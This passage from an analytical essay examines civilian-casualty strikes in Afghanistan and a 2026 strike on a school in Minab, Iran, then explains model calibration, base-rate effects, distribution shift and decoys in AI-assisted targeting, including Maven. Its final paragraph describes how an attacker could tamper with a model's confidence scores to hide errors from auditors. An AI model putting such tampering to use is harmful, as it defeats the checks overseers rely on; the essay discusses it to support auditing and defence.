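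In this case, American forces had plenty of time. They watched the convoy for more than four hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011). The analysts' doubts reached the drone crew, but the crew made them sound weaker when passing them on.

Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay that draws on the investigation's files, follows the messages minute by minute. At 5:36 a.m. the analysts reported at least one child near a vehicle, and two minutes later they reported two. The drone's camera operator did not believe children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children but not rifles. He then told the ground team that there were "two possible children", though the analysts had not used the word "possible". Minutes later, after seeing what looked like a scuffle, he reported the potential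 use of human shields without consulting the analysts.

Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) includes the radio exchange before a strike whose dead included two children. By 7:38 the pilot was describing 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children. When the ground team asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers, he said they were probably in their early teens.

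Reports of weapons became more certain as they were passed on. At 5:34 the analysts reported a possible weapon on one man. Two minutes later, the log at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar recorded positive identification of 43 to 55 people in two groups carrying weapons. Warning about civilians should require less evidence than identifying a target, although the pilot had objected that the analysts needed less evidence to report a child than a rifle.

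The ground commander could have called off the strike, and his headquarters could have questioned it. The night duty officer at headquarters had been in the post for three weeks. He made no log entries for two hours and did not wake his superiors. Nobody consulted the military lawyers. A precautionary request for air cover turned into an emergency call as it was passed along, so the helicopter crews took off believing American troops were already under fire.

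Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, concluded that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" evidence that the convoy was not hostile. He called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, 2010). He was also surprised to learn that a civilian contractor had overseen the analysts (Los Angeles Times, 2011). In the recorded arguments, however, the crew disputed what the analysts had seen and did not mention who employed them.

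General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. He approved recommendations for better training of command posts, standard terminology and new Air Force guidance on drones. Standard terms would make it harder to change "child" to "possible child". A confidence threshold would have helped little, because the analysts had already reported the children. Sending the analysts' original messages directly to the ground commander might have helped more.

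### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike on a car in Kabul killed three men and seven children. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence indicated that more attacks were imminent. US forces watched the car for eight hours and decided that its driver was about to attack the airport, but neither the car nor anyone in it posed a threat.

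Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. His report is classified, but a public summary, the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the mistaken strike to execution errors, confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes) and communication breakdowns. Said found that those involved had sincerely believed the car was a threat and had not broken the law of war. The summary does not name anyone who raised a doubt or who could have stopped the strike.

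Eight hours of watching can make a mistake worse. As a simplified example, suppose analysts start with a 10% suspicion that a car carries a bomb, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then see five things, such as a stop at an office or a container being loaded into the boot, and judge each to be twice as likely if the driver is an attacker. Each observation doubles the odds, which reach 32 to 9, or about 78%. But if ordinary drivers do these things just as often, the probability is still 10%. A model that interpreted each observation in light of the first suspicion would make the same mistake and pass a 75% threshold on weak evidence alone.

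Said recommended procedures to reduce the risk of confirmation bias, though the summary does not describe them. One possibility is to show the footage to an analyst who has not heard about the suspicion. Said also recommended sharing information more widely during an operation and reviewing how forces check for civilians before a strike. The assessment of who was near the car had also been wrong, and a threshold for identifying the car would not have corrected that error.

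An earlier investigation, into a 2018 allegation of civilian casualties in Somalia, proposed something closer to deferral. The released pages, which The Intercept published as *Attachment 3-2*, describe "perceived pressure" to produce results quickly. They recommend that analysts put accuracy before speed, that staff report discrepancies to the task force at any stage of a strike, and that anyone in the operations centre be able to speak up. Such rules might have prompted someone on the Vincennes to follow up the warning about an airliner. They would have helped less in Uruzgan, where the analysts did speak up and the crew overruled them.

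### Evidence that holding fire works

Restraint worked in some recorded cases. Cox reports that the day before the Vincennes fired, another American cruiser, the Halsey, warned two Iranian aircraft by radio and they turned away. Carlson recalled that Iranian military aircraft usually went home when an American ship pointed its missile radar at them. The Vincennes and Carlson's ship both tried this on the airliner, and it kept coming. But an airliner has no equipment to detect such a radar, so its failure to react suggested, if anything, that it was civilian.

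Checking a target's identity again can also create risks. Fogarty records that in June 1988 the US warship Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight on its approach to Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and narrowly missed another airliner. A precaution may endanger the people it is meant to protect even when it is safe for the ship, and decisions about how often to use it should take that risk into account.

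Casualty data can be a better test of restraint than single incidents. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, used military incident reports from Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 to compare drone strikes with strikes by conventional aircraft. Drones were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties, according to the summary of the study in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, even though they can watch a target for hours. Drones and jets may have had different kinds of targets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the aircraft. But it counts against the idea that more time to look is enough to prevent mistakes.

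Uruzgan also supports the conclusion that patience helps only if somebody uses the time to test the identification. McChrystal had urged his forces to show "tactical patience", which means letting a situation develop before using force, and McHale praised the ground commander for showing it. A heavily armed AC-130 aircraft left at 5:34 without firing because the convoy was still too far away, and the commander waited for hours afterwards. In that time the drone crew became more convinced that the convoy was hostile, and headquarters did not examine the evidence.

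One way to evaluate an order to be patient before striking is to compare similar operations from before and after it took effect. The comparison would have to include civilian deaths, friendly losses and real targets that escaped. Investigations of individual strikes cannot provide this comparison because each covers only one outcome.

### The selection problem

A commander considering a strike may hit a real target, hit a civilian by mistake, spare a civilian or let a real target go. Investigators mostly study mistaken strikes on civilians, because somebody has died who should not have. They sometimes study a decision to let a real target go, if that target later kills people. When a commander correctly spares a civilian, there is usually nothing to investigate.

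The Halsey's warning is on record largely because Crowe and later historians mentioned it as background to the next day's disaster. Crews must have made many similar decisions over the Gulf, where at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in one week that July. Some crews probably identified an airliner at once, while others may have come close to firing. Without records of those cases, nobody can calculate how often doubt led to restraint, or how often that restraint was correct.

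Even mistaken strikes can be missing from the record. Shortly after the launch, the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14. Crowe then told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that both statements were wrong. Nobody could overlook an overdue airliner, but if forces kill a few people in a remote valley and report them as fighters, there may be nothing comparable to correct the record. The first reviews of the Kabul strike also got the facts wrong.

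The published reports can be incomplete too. Cox notes that the public version of Fogarty's report initially omitted that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats. This detail matters in judging who could have prevented the shootdown, since a decision to stay out might have spared Rogers the time pressure that Fogarty emphasised.

Militaries that learn mainly from disasters also tend to set policy to prevent the last one. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the American frigate Stark. Commanders then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Fogarty lists the Stark among the influences on Rogers's decision 14 months later. A military that adjusted a model's threshold for recommending targets after each disaster could likewise lower it after a missed attack and raise it after a civilian death.

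The four cases therefore cannot show how many justified strikes a given threshold would have prevented. To estimate that, a military would have to log every case in which a person or a model withheld a recommendation, and then establish what the object was. The second step is much harder because, for example, nobody may ever find out what a truck was carrying once it has driven away.

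## The Minab school strike and doubt that never reached the decision

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A preliminary American assessment found that the United States was responsible. The strike went ahead even though an analyst had noticed years earlier that the building was no longer military, and American target databases carried warnings that their Iranian records were out of date.

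### From naval compound to school

The school building once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that satellite images from 2013 show the school and base as a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and the school had its own entrance. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* A satellite image from December 2025 showed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

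*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the morning of the attack. It was a school day, and hundreds of pupils were probably inside when staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40. Staff phoned parents to come and collect their children, and some families were still on their way when the missile hit. Just Security puts the strike between 10:00 and 10:45. Explosions damaged at least five buildings across the compound.

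Sources disagree on the number of dead. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff. It puts the total between 157 and 168. A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165, and Defense One (2026) gave 175. The Associated Press reports Iranian state media's figure of 168 as the total, but CNN reports 168 children plus 14 adults, which would make 182. The Airwars count is the best documented because it is based on names, though its researchers had to work from outside Iran.

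The Pentagon has been slow to explain what happened. Within a week, military analysts had completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which indicated that American forces had hit the school. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, a full intelligence review usually carried out by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Egypt Independent, 2026), a CNN report. An official replied that a separate, independent investigation had replaced it. Those investigators gave their findings to US Central Command in April. Lawmakers demanded in July that the Pentagon publish the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but they were still unpublished on 23 October. After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon accepted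 responsibility and gave details in less than a month. For Minab, most of the public evidence about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

### The analyst's note and the official database

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. A letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) complains that the school was on lists of "verified targets".

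The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's spending watchdog reported long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Old data was a familiar problem. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old.

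The New York Times reported that the imagery of the Minab building was seven years old, while CNN's sources described the intelligence as about a decade old. If the Times is right, the image already showed the fence and the separate entrance, yet the building was still labeled military. In that case, a newer photograph alone would not have been enough, because someone also had to check whether the label still matched the image.

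### What happened before the strike

Specialist analysts designate a building as a target years in advance. Once it is in the database, it may go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike, a former senior defence official says in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*.

The Semafor news report *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how reviewers usually make a last check of targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. Reviewers who saw only the old record would have had little reason to, so the check most likely to reveal the fence depended on someone already being suspicious.

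American doctrine also provides for target vetting but makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unknown whether it used this process. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career field and said he could barely find people for the work as early as 2017.

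Alerts in the platform where staff develop targets gave senior commanders a general warning to re-verify old intelligence, but the commanders ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of the same CNN report by China's state news agency, adds that both MIDB and MARS marked the Iranian records as needing an update before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the mobile ones that most directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority records, including Minab's, were not updated.

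The analyst's note never arrived. If it had, the school would probably have been taken off the list, since Semafor's experts say that a target identified as a school is removed. The database alerts did arrive, but they covered so many Iranian records that they gave commanders no particular reason to worry about Minab. They also only flagged targets and did not remove them from the list.

Staff cuts left fewer people to act on such warnings. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that Hegseth's cuts stopped the centre's work on no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Bryant's colleagues already knew that the list was out of date. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays Bloomberg's September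 report that the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site. A Central Command spokesman denied that only one person did this work but would not give another number, according to TribLive. A full team might still have missed the school if it had worked from the same database.

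### The dispute over the role of AI

Claude, the model behind Maven's language tools, came under suspicion early. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One cautioned in March against describing the military's system as Claude-based, since Claude is one part of Maven. Albergotti describes Claude's role more narrowly, as scanning and summarising documents. Public reporting has not established that a language model picked the school.

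Semafor's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who had built the target lists over decades. They said that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a deliberate target. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, but software would find such a listing only if someone had set it up to search for one.

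Bloomberg's September account of the unreleased inquiry gives AI a larger role. According to Erfan's summary, investigators listed overreliance on AI as a cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. To hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, staff used Maven to cut the time for building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the inquiry.

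The accounts from March and September can be reconciled. People had left a wrong label in the database, and Maven could still have recommended the site because of it. If staff thought the software was checking the records, they would also have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. Lawfare rejects the focus on whether AI was involved and holds the Defense Department responsible. Völkerrechtsblog would extend the duty to verify targets to the reliability of the software, which fits this case well because staff were apparently relying on a check that did not exist.

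*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that former officials said the AI systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do. That may be true, but it is a weak defence if nobody programmed them to question an old record.

### Palantir's reply and the later changes to Maven

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. After Minab, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, looking for anything that would disqualify the target and flagging inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Palantir had this function within seven months, which suggests that such a check was technically possible. The change does not prove that Palantir was at fault, since a company can add a check it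 never promised.

The new function was one of dozens of changes made by Palantir, Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a separate Bloomberg report. The military also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Officials stress that Maven does not remove targets by itself, and it cannot correct the official database. The new function therefore only produces flags, and commanders had already bypassed flags before Minab. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that by November, Palantir was emphasising civilian protection in its pitch to Washington. A military buying the software would need to know how many stale records the function catches and what users do with its warnings.

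### How a model can be confident in a wrong record

A model's confidence score reflects how well its inputs support its output. If the inputs are a database entry for a naval facility and a matching image from 2013, a high score is reasonable. But those inputs cannot show whether the building has changed since 2013.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Let p be the probability that a label was right when an analyst entered it, and r the chance that a building changes use in any one year. If a wrong label never becomes right by accident, the probability that the label is still right after t years is:

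p × (1 − r)^t

Suppose a label has a 98% chance of being right when it is assigned (p) and a 2% chance of becoming outdated each year (r). After ten years it has only about an 80% chance of being right, but a model that ignores the date will still report 98%, so raising the threshold to 95% would not make it withhold the recommendation. These numbers are invented, and the real rate of change varies widely. A missile launcher can move within an hour, while an ammunition bunker may serve the same purpose for decades.

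Central Command officers reportedly created the Minab strike coordinates from outdated DIA data without checking it against current imagery. A target list, a set of coordinates and a language model's summary may all agree because they come from the same database entry, even if that entry is wrong. A model that counts them as three sources will become more confident without any new evidence.

### Checks on the age and agreement of records

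The most basic safeguard is an expiry date on every target record. With the figures above and a minimum probability of 90%, a building's label would expire after a little over four years. That period has to start from the date of the evidence. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its label, and if opening the file had restarted the period, the record would have appeared current.

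The software should stop recommending a target when its record expires, but protection under a no-strike list should continue after an entry expires. A protected school should stay protected until somebody confirms that it has closed. Otherwise, a shortage of staff to update the list would gradually turn schools into permissible targets.

With source tracing, each item of evidence carries a record of where it came from, and the software counts all items derived from the same original as one source. An analyst can then see that three apparent confirmations of a naval base all come from one old DIA entry.

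The software can also compare each target with public maps, business listings and recent commercial images. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for human review. If a public map shows a school at the site, the software should withhold the target. The listing doesn't settle what the building is, because public sources can be wrong and an enemy could list a barracks as a school. A missing listing proves very little, since many small schools and clinics may never appear online.

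When sources conflict, the software should withhold the recommendation until a named person has resolved the conflict and recorded why. It should not average the sources, because five old reports of a naval base could then outweigh one recent picture of a playground. This check works only on sources the software can reach, so it would have missed the 2019 note, which sat in an unlinked tool. An expiry date would have worked without the note.

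Commanders could still override any of these checks. But if the software withholds expired targets by default, an officer has to restore each one by name, which is harder to do in a hurry than ignoring a warning that covers much of a database.

### Applying the checks to the Minab record

If software had applied these rules to the school building on 27 February 2026, the day before the strike, it would have withheld the recommendation before finding any sign of a school, because the probability that the military label was still right was below 90%. Under the formula, that probability was about 75% if the evidence for the label dated from 2013, and about 85% if it dated from 2019 and the label had been right then.

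It would then have looked for newer evidence and found the December 2025 image, which shows a fence, a separate entrance and people apparently playing in the courtyard. If such a scene is 20 times as likely at a civilian site as at a military one, the probability that the military label is correct falls from 75% (odds of 3:1) to about 13% (odds of 3:20).

The software would then have deferred the case to an analyst, with the 2013 and 2025 images side by side and a question about whether the building had changed use. Once the analyst recognised the school, they would have added it to the no-strike list and corrected the official database, so that the old label did not return through another system. If the 2025 image had instead shown naval stores and no sign of civilians, the analyst could have renewed the record and restored the target.

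The same rule would have held up the naval buildings next door if their records were equally old, and probably many other Iranian targets. If 300 of the first 1,000 targets had expired records and each took 20 minutes to check, ten analysts would have needed ten hours. Ambiguous sites would have taken longer, and the analysts were already busy with missile launchers. But the buildings could not move, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so they could have allowed time for the checks.

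## Whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted

A confidence score can be wrong even when every record behind it is up to date. If a classifier scores the truck at dusk 0.72 for "military supply vehicle", a commander will probably read this as a 72% chance that the label is right. That is correct only if about 72% of labels with this score are right.

### Calibration and how to measure it

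Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often a model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. Formally, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies this condition for every confidence level p:

P(label is correct | confidence = p) = p

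Researchers cannot test this at every possible value of p, so they sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The table shows invented results for 1,000 vehicles.

| Stated confidence | Vehicles | Correct labels | Observed accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 300 | 165 | 55% | 0 |
| 65% | 300 | 192 | 64% | 1 |
| 75% | 250 | 180 | 72% | 3 |
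| 85% | 100 | 78 | 78% | 7 |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and weights each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, n is the total number of cases, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. For the table, the result is 3 percentage points, which is better than the 4 to 10 points Guo and colleagues typically measured in the networks they tested. But if a commander set the threshold at 90%, only the 50 cases in the bottom row would produce recommendations, and 15 of those recommendations would be wrong.

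The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is 25 points in this example and would reveal the problem. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses. It can be unreliable, though, because a bin may contain so few cases that a handful of lucky or unlucky results changes its accuracy substantially.

Both measures treat all labels alike. A model that is underconfident about civilian trucks and overconfident about rocket carriers can look well calibrated, because the two errors cancel out within a bin. A military buyer should therefore ask for calibration results on the target labels alone.

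A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. If 1% of the vehicles in a district carry rockets, a model that gives every vehicle a 1% chance of carrying rockets is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help identify which vehicles carry them.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were often overconfident. One 110-layer image classifier had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% on a test with 100 categories. A model's training score improves as it gives the correct label a higher probability, so it can still improve its score by becoming more confident even after it classifies nearly all its training images correctly. Guo and colleagues thought this helped explain the overconfidence but did not claim to have proved the cause. Their networks are nearly a decade old, and newer designs may behave differently.

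Their preferred correction, temperature scaling, uses a single number. A classifier first gives each label k a raw score z_k and then converts the raw scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T before the conversion:

confidence = the largest value of e^(z_k ÷ T) ÷ Σ e^(z_j ÷ T)

The sum runs over all the labels. Engineers choose T using labelled examples held back from training. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. With two possible labels and a T of 2, for example, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%, and 85% becomes 70%.

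This simple correction cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, and another network's from 9.2% to 1.9% on a set of bird photographs. A more elaborate method, matrix scaling, raised the error on the birds to 21.1% because it had too many parameters to fit with so few examples. Militaries often have few labelled images of enemy equipment, so they have good reason to prefer the simple correction.

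Temperature scaling does not make any label more accurate, and with only two labels it also leaves the cases in the same order of confidence. For example, a model might give a builder's truck a 95% chance of being a rocket carrier and a real rocket carrier 85%. If scaling lowers these scores to 81% and 70%, any threshold low enough to include the real rocket carrier still includes the builder's truck. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on models that abstain, Rabanser (2025) explains why calibration alone cannot fix such ranking errors.

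Buyers comparing models should see results with and without the correction. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports both, because differences in overall confidence can hide other differences between models. Buyers should also ask where the held-back examples came from. Guo and colleagues assume that they come from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on, which is hard to ensure in a war.

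### How rare targets make a good detector unreliable

Suppose a village has 1,000 people, of whom 10 are fighters. A detector catches 90% of the fighters and wrongly marks 5% of everyone else. It will mark 9 fighters and about 50 civilians, so a mark is right only about 15% of the time:

P(fighter | mark) = (0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The developer may have tested the same detector on 500 fighters and 500 civilians. In that test it would mark 450 fighters and 25 civilians, so 95% of its marks would be correct. If engineers calibrated the confidence score on that test, the detector would also report 95% in the village. The Patriot batteries in Iraq had a similar problem, because friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

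Engineers can correct for this if they know how many fighters to expect. The detector is 18 times as likely to mark a fighter as it is to mark a civilian, so a mark raises the odds that someone is a fighter from 1:99 to 18:99, or about 15%. But intelligence staff rarely know the true share of fighters, and the result depends heavily on it. If the village had 20 fighters instead of 10, a mark would be right about 27% of the time.

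For 90% of its marks to be correct in a group of 10 fighters and 990 civilians, the detector could wrongly mark only one civilian. Adding a second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct marks from 15% to about 77% for people both detectors marked, but only if their mistakes were independent. Two models that analyse the same blurred frame are likely to make the same mistakes, such as taking a farmer's spade for a rifle.

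Long after American forces began using Maven to find Russian targets in Ukraine, it still made ten false detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce about 1,000 false detections. If the area held 50 real targets and Maven found them all, fewer than 5% of its detections would be correct.

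### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar objects

A confidence score of 50% can have two causes. The first is an ambiguous image. If a tarpaulin hides a truck's load, and rockets and pipes make the same shape underneath it, more training images won't help the classifier tell them apart. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. The second cause is a lack of relevant training data, for example when the truck is a foreign type that rarely appears in the training set. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more examples would reduce it.

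The boundary between ambiguous and unfamiliar cases depends on the sensor, since a load that is ambiguous in a daylight image may be obvious on radar. The two cases also call for different responses. If a load is hidden, the staff can send another sensor or wait for the crew to unload. If a truck is unfamiliar, they can ask an analyst who knows the vehicle and then add its picture to the training data.

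Engineers can separate the two kinds of uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task. If five models all give the truck a score near 50%, the image itself is probably ambiguous. If they give 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such a truck. Training and running several large models takes a lot of computation. Rabanser's version takes less because it combines copies of one model saved at different points in its training.

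Agreement within an ensemble can be misleading, because models trained on the same desert footage may all make the same mistake in a forest.

Evidential deep learning trains a single model to report how much evidence it has for each label. In the standard version, e_k is the evidence for label k, K is the number of labels, and the overall uncertainty u is:

u = K ÷ Σ (e_k + 1)

When a model choosing between two labels has no evidence for either, its uncertainty, u, is 1, the maximum. With 49 units of evidence for each label, u is only 0.02. The model would give a truck a 50% chance of carrying rockets in both cases, but only in the second would it have strong evidence, split evenly between the labels.

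DAIS's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a summary of research for military coalitions by Cardiff University and the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that evidential models can detect unfamiliar inputs and that their accuracy rose when they deferred their most uncertain cases. The researchers suggest using the method in target classifiers to alert commanders when conditions have changed too much for reliable recommendations. However, they had tested their initial methods only on simulated and academic data, and they called for military datasets to continue the work. An evidential model's evidence values also come from a trained network, so they too can be wrong on images unlike those in training.

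Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. Some early methods looked for low confidence, so they missed unfamiliar inputs to which the model assigned high confidence. Other methods compare the network's internal representation of a new image with its representations of the training images, and withhold the output if the difference is too large. This check might catch a sudden change of camera angle, but it would do little for a builder's truck that closely resembles the rocket carriers in the training data.

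### Changes of angle, place and weather

The clearest public example of a model's stated confidence being wrong under distribution shift (a difference between a model's training or test data and the data it receives in use) is a US Air Force test disclosed in 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described it in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy fell to about 25%, while its stated confidence was 90%.

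Simpson's figures were approximate, but the gap is large even with a generous allowance for error. A confidence threshold of 85% would not have stopped the program's typical output. Temperature scaling would not have helped either if the engineers had chosen T using images from the first sensor.

Simpson blamed the training data. More varied data would help, but it is far harder for the Air Force to photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle than for a carmaker to film pedestrians. Some developers fill the gap with artificial images generated from real ones. These can add new angles, but developers still have to guess how the real object would look under conditions they have never observed.

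More recent figures concern Maven. Most come from either a 2024 Bloomberg report on Pentagon data, relayed by Air Force Times, or Manson's book. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the book.

| Conditions | Published result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
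| Philippines | 30% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Overall, published 2024 | About 60% correct, against 84% for human analysts | Air Force Times |
| Bad weather or poor visibility, published 2024 | Below 30% correct | Air Force Times |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because they come from different tests and the accounts do not define "success" or "correct" in the same way. But they do show how much performance depends on the setting. Models that worked against Afghanistan's dusty yellow ground failed much more often when people walked in front of green jungle in the Philippines. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* notes that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that the analysts who scored 84% worked with the 18th Airborne Corps. Other analysts might do better or worse.

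None of the Maven figures include the software's reported confidence. If a model that is right 60% of the time reported 60% confidence, the commander would at least know how much to rely on it, but the same model would be dangerous if it reported 90%. The human figure also doesn't show whether the analysts were less sure about the 16% they got wrong.

The figures may also be out of date. CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven has improved dramatically since its 2023 and 2024 exercises, but it gives no newer accuracy rate. More recently, the president of the defence company Shield AI told Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* that munitions using its software strike targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts. That is a hit rate, so it could count a strike on a builder's truck as a success if the munition hit where the operator aimed.

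A detector that is far too unreliable to nominate targets can still be useful for drawing attention to something, such as the presence of civilians. Kraus recounts that an early Maven algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone about to strike, and Maven later found him in the same footage in under a second.

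Small disturbances can also interrupt detection. Manson, interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, explains that early versions of Maven analysed each video frame separately, so the marks flickered on and off as the software found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. At sea, spray on a drone's lens could interrupt the tracking of a ship. Combining frames reduces the flicker, but thirty frames of the same blurred truck are not thirty independent observations.

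A model can also identify an object correctly but get its location wrong. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven images in Ukraine were off by as much as 50 metres. The school in Minab stood less than 100 yards from the naval installation, so an error of that size would cover more than half the distance between them. The software should report confidence in an object's identity separately from the accuracy of its coordinates, because the first does not measure the second.

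### Camouflage and decoys

Unlike weather, an enemy can choose whatever changes fool the model. Camouflage mainly makes models miss targets. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also confused Maven's algorithms in Ukraine, although nobody had altered the tanks to fool the software.

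A good decoy looks like a real launcher, so a model that relies on appearance should give it a high score, and a check for unfamiliar images may not flag it. Suppose a model labels objects "launcher" with 95% confidence, and those labels are right 95% of the time when there are almost no decoys. If the enemy then sets out three convincing decoys for every real launcher, less than 25% of the labels will be right, but the stated confidence will still be 95%. Striking a decoy wastes a missile, and if the decoy stands beside a house, the strike may also kill the people inside.

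Someone with access to the model could tamper with its confidence scores directly. Rabanser shows that an attacker can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide its errors or deny service while keeping its accuracy high, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss the tampering. Rabanser's defence combines calibration checks with cryptographic proof that the software ran the model the auditors approved.

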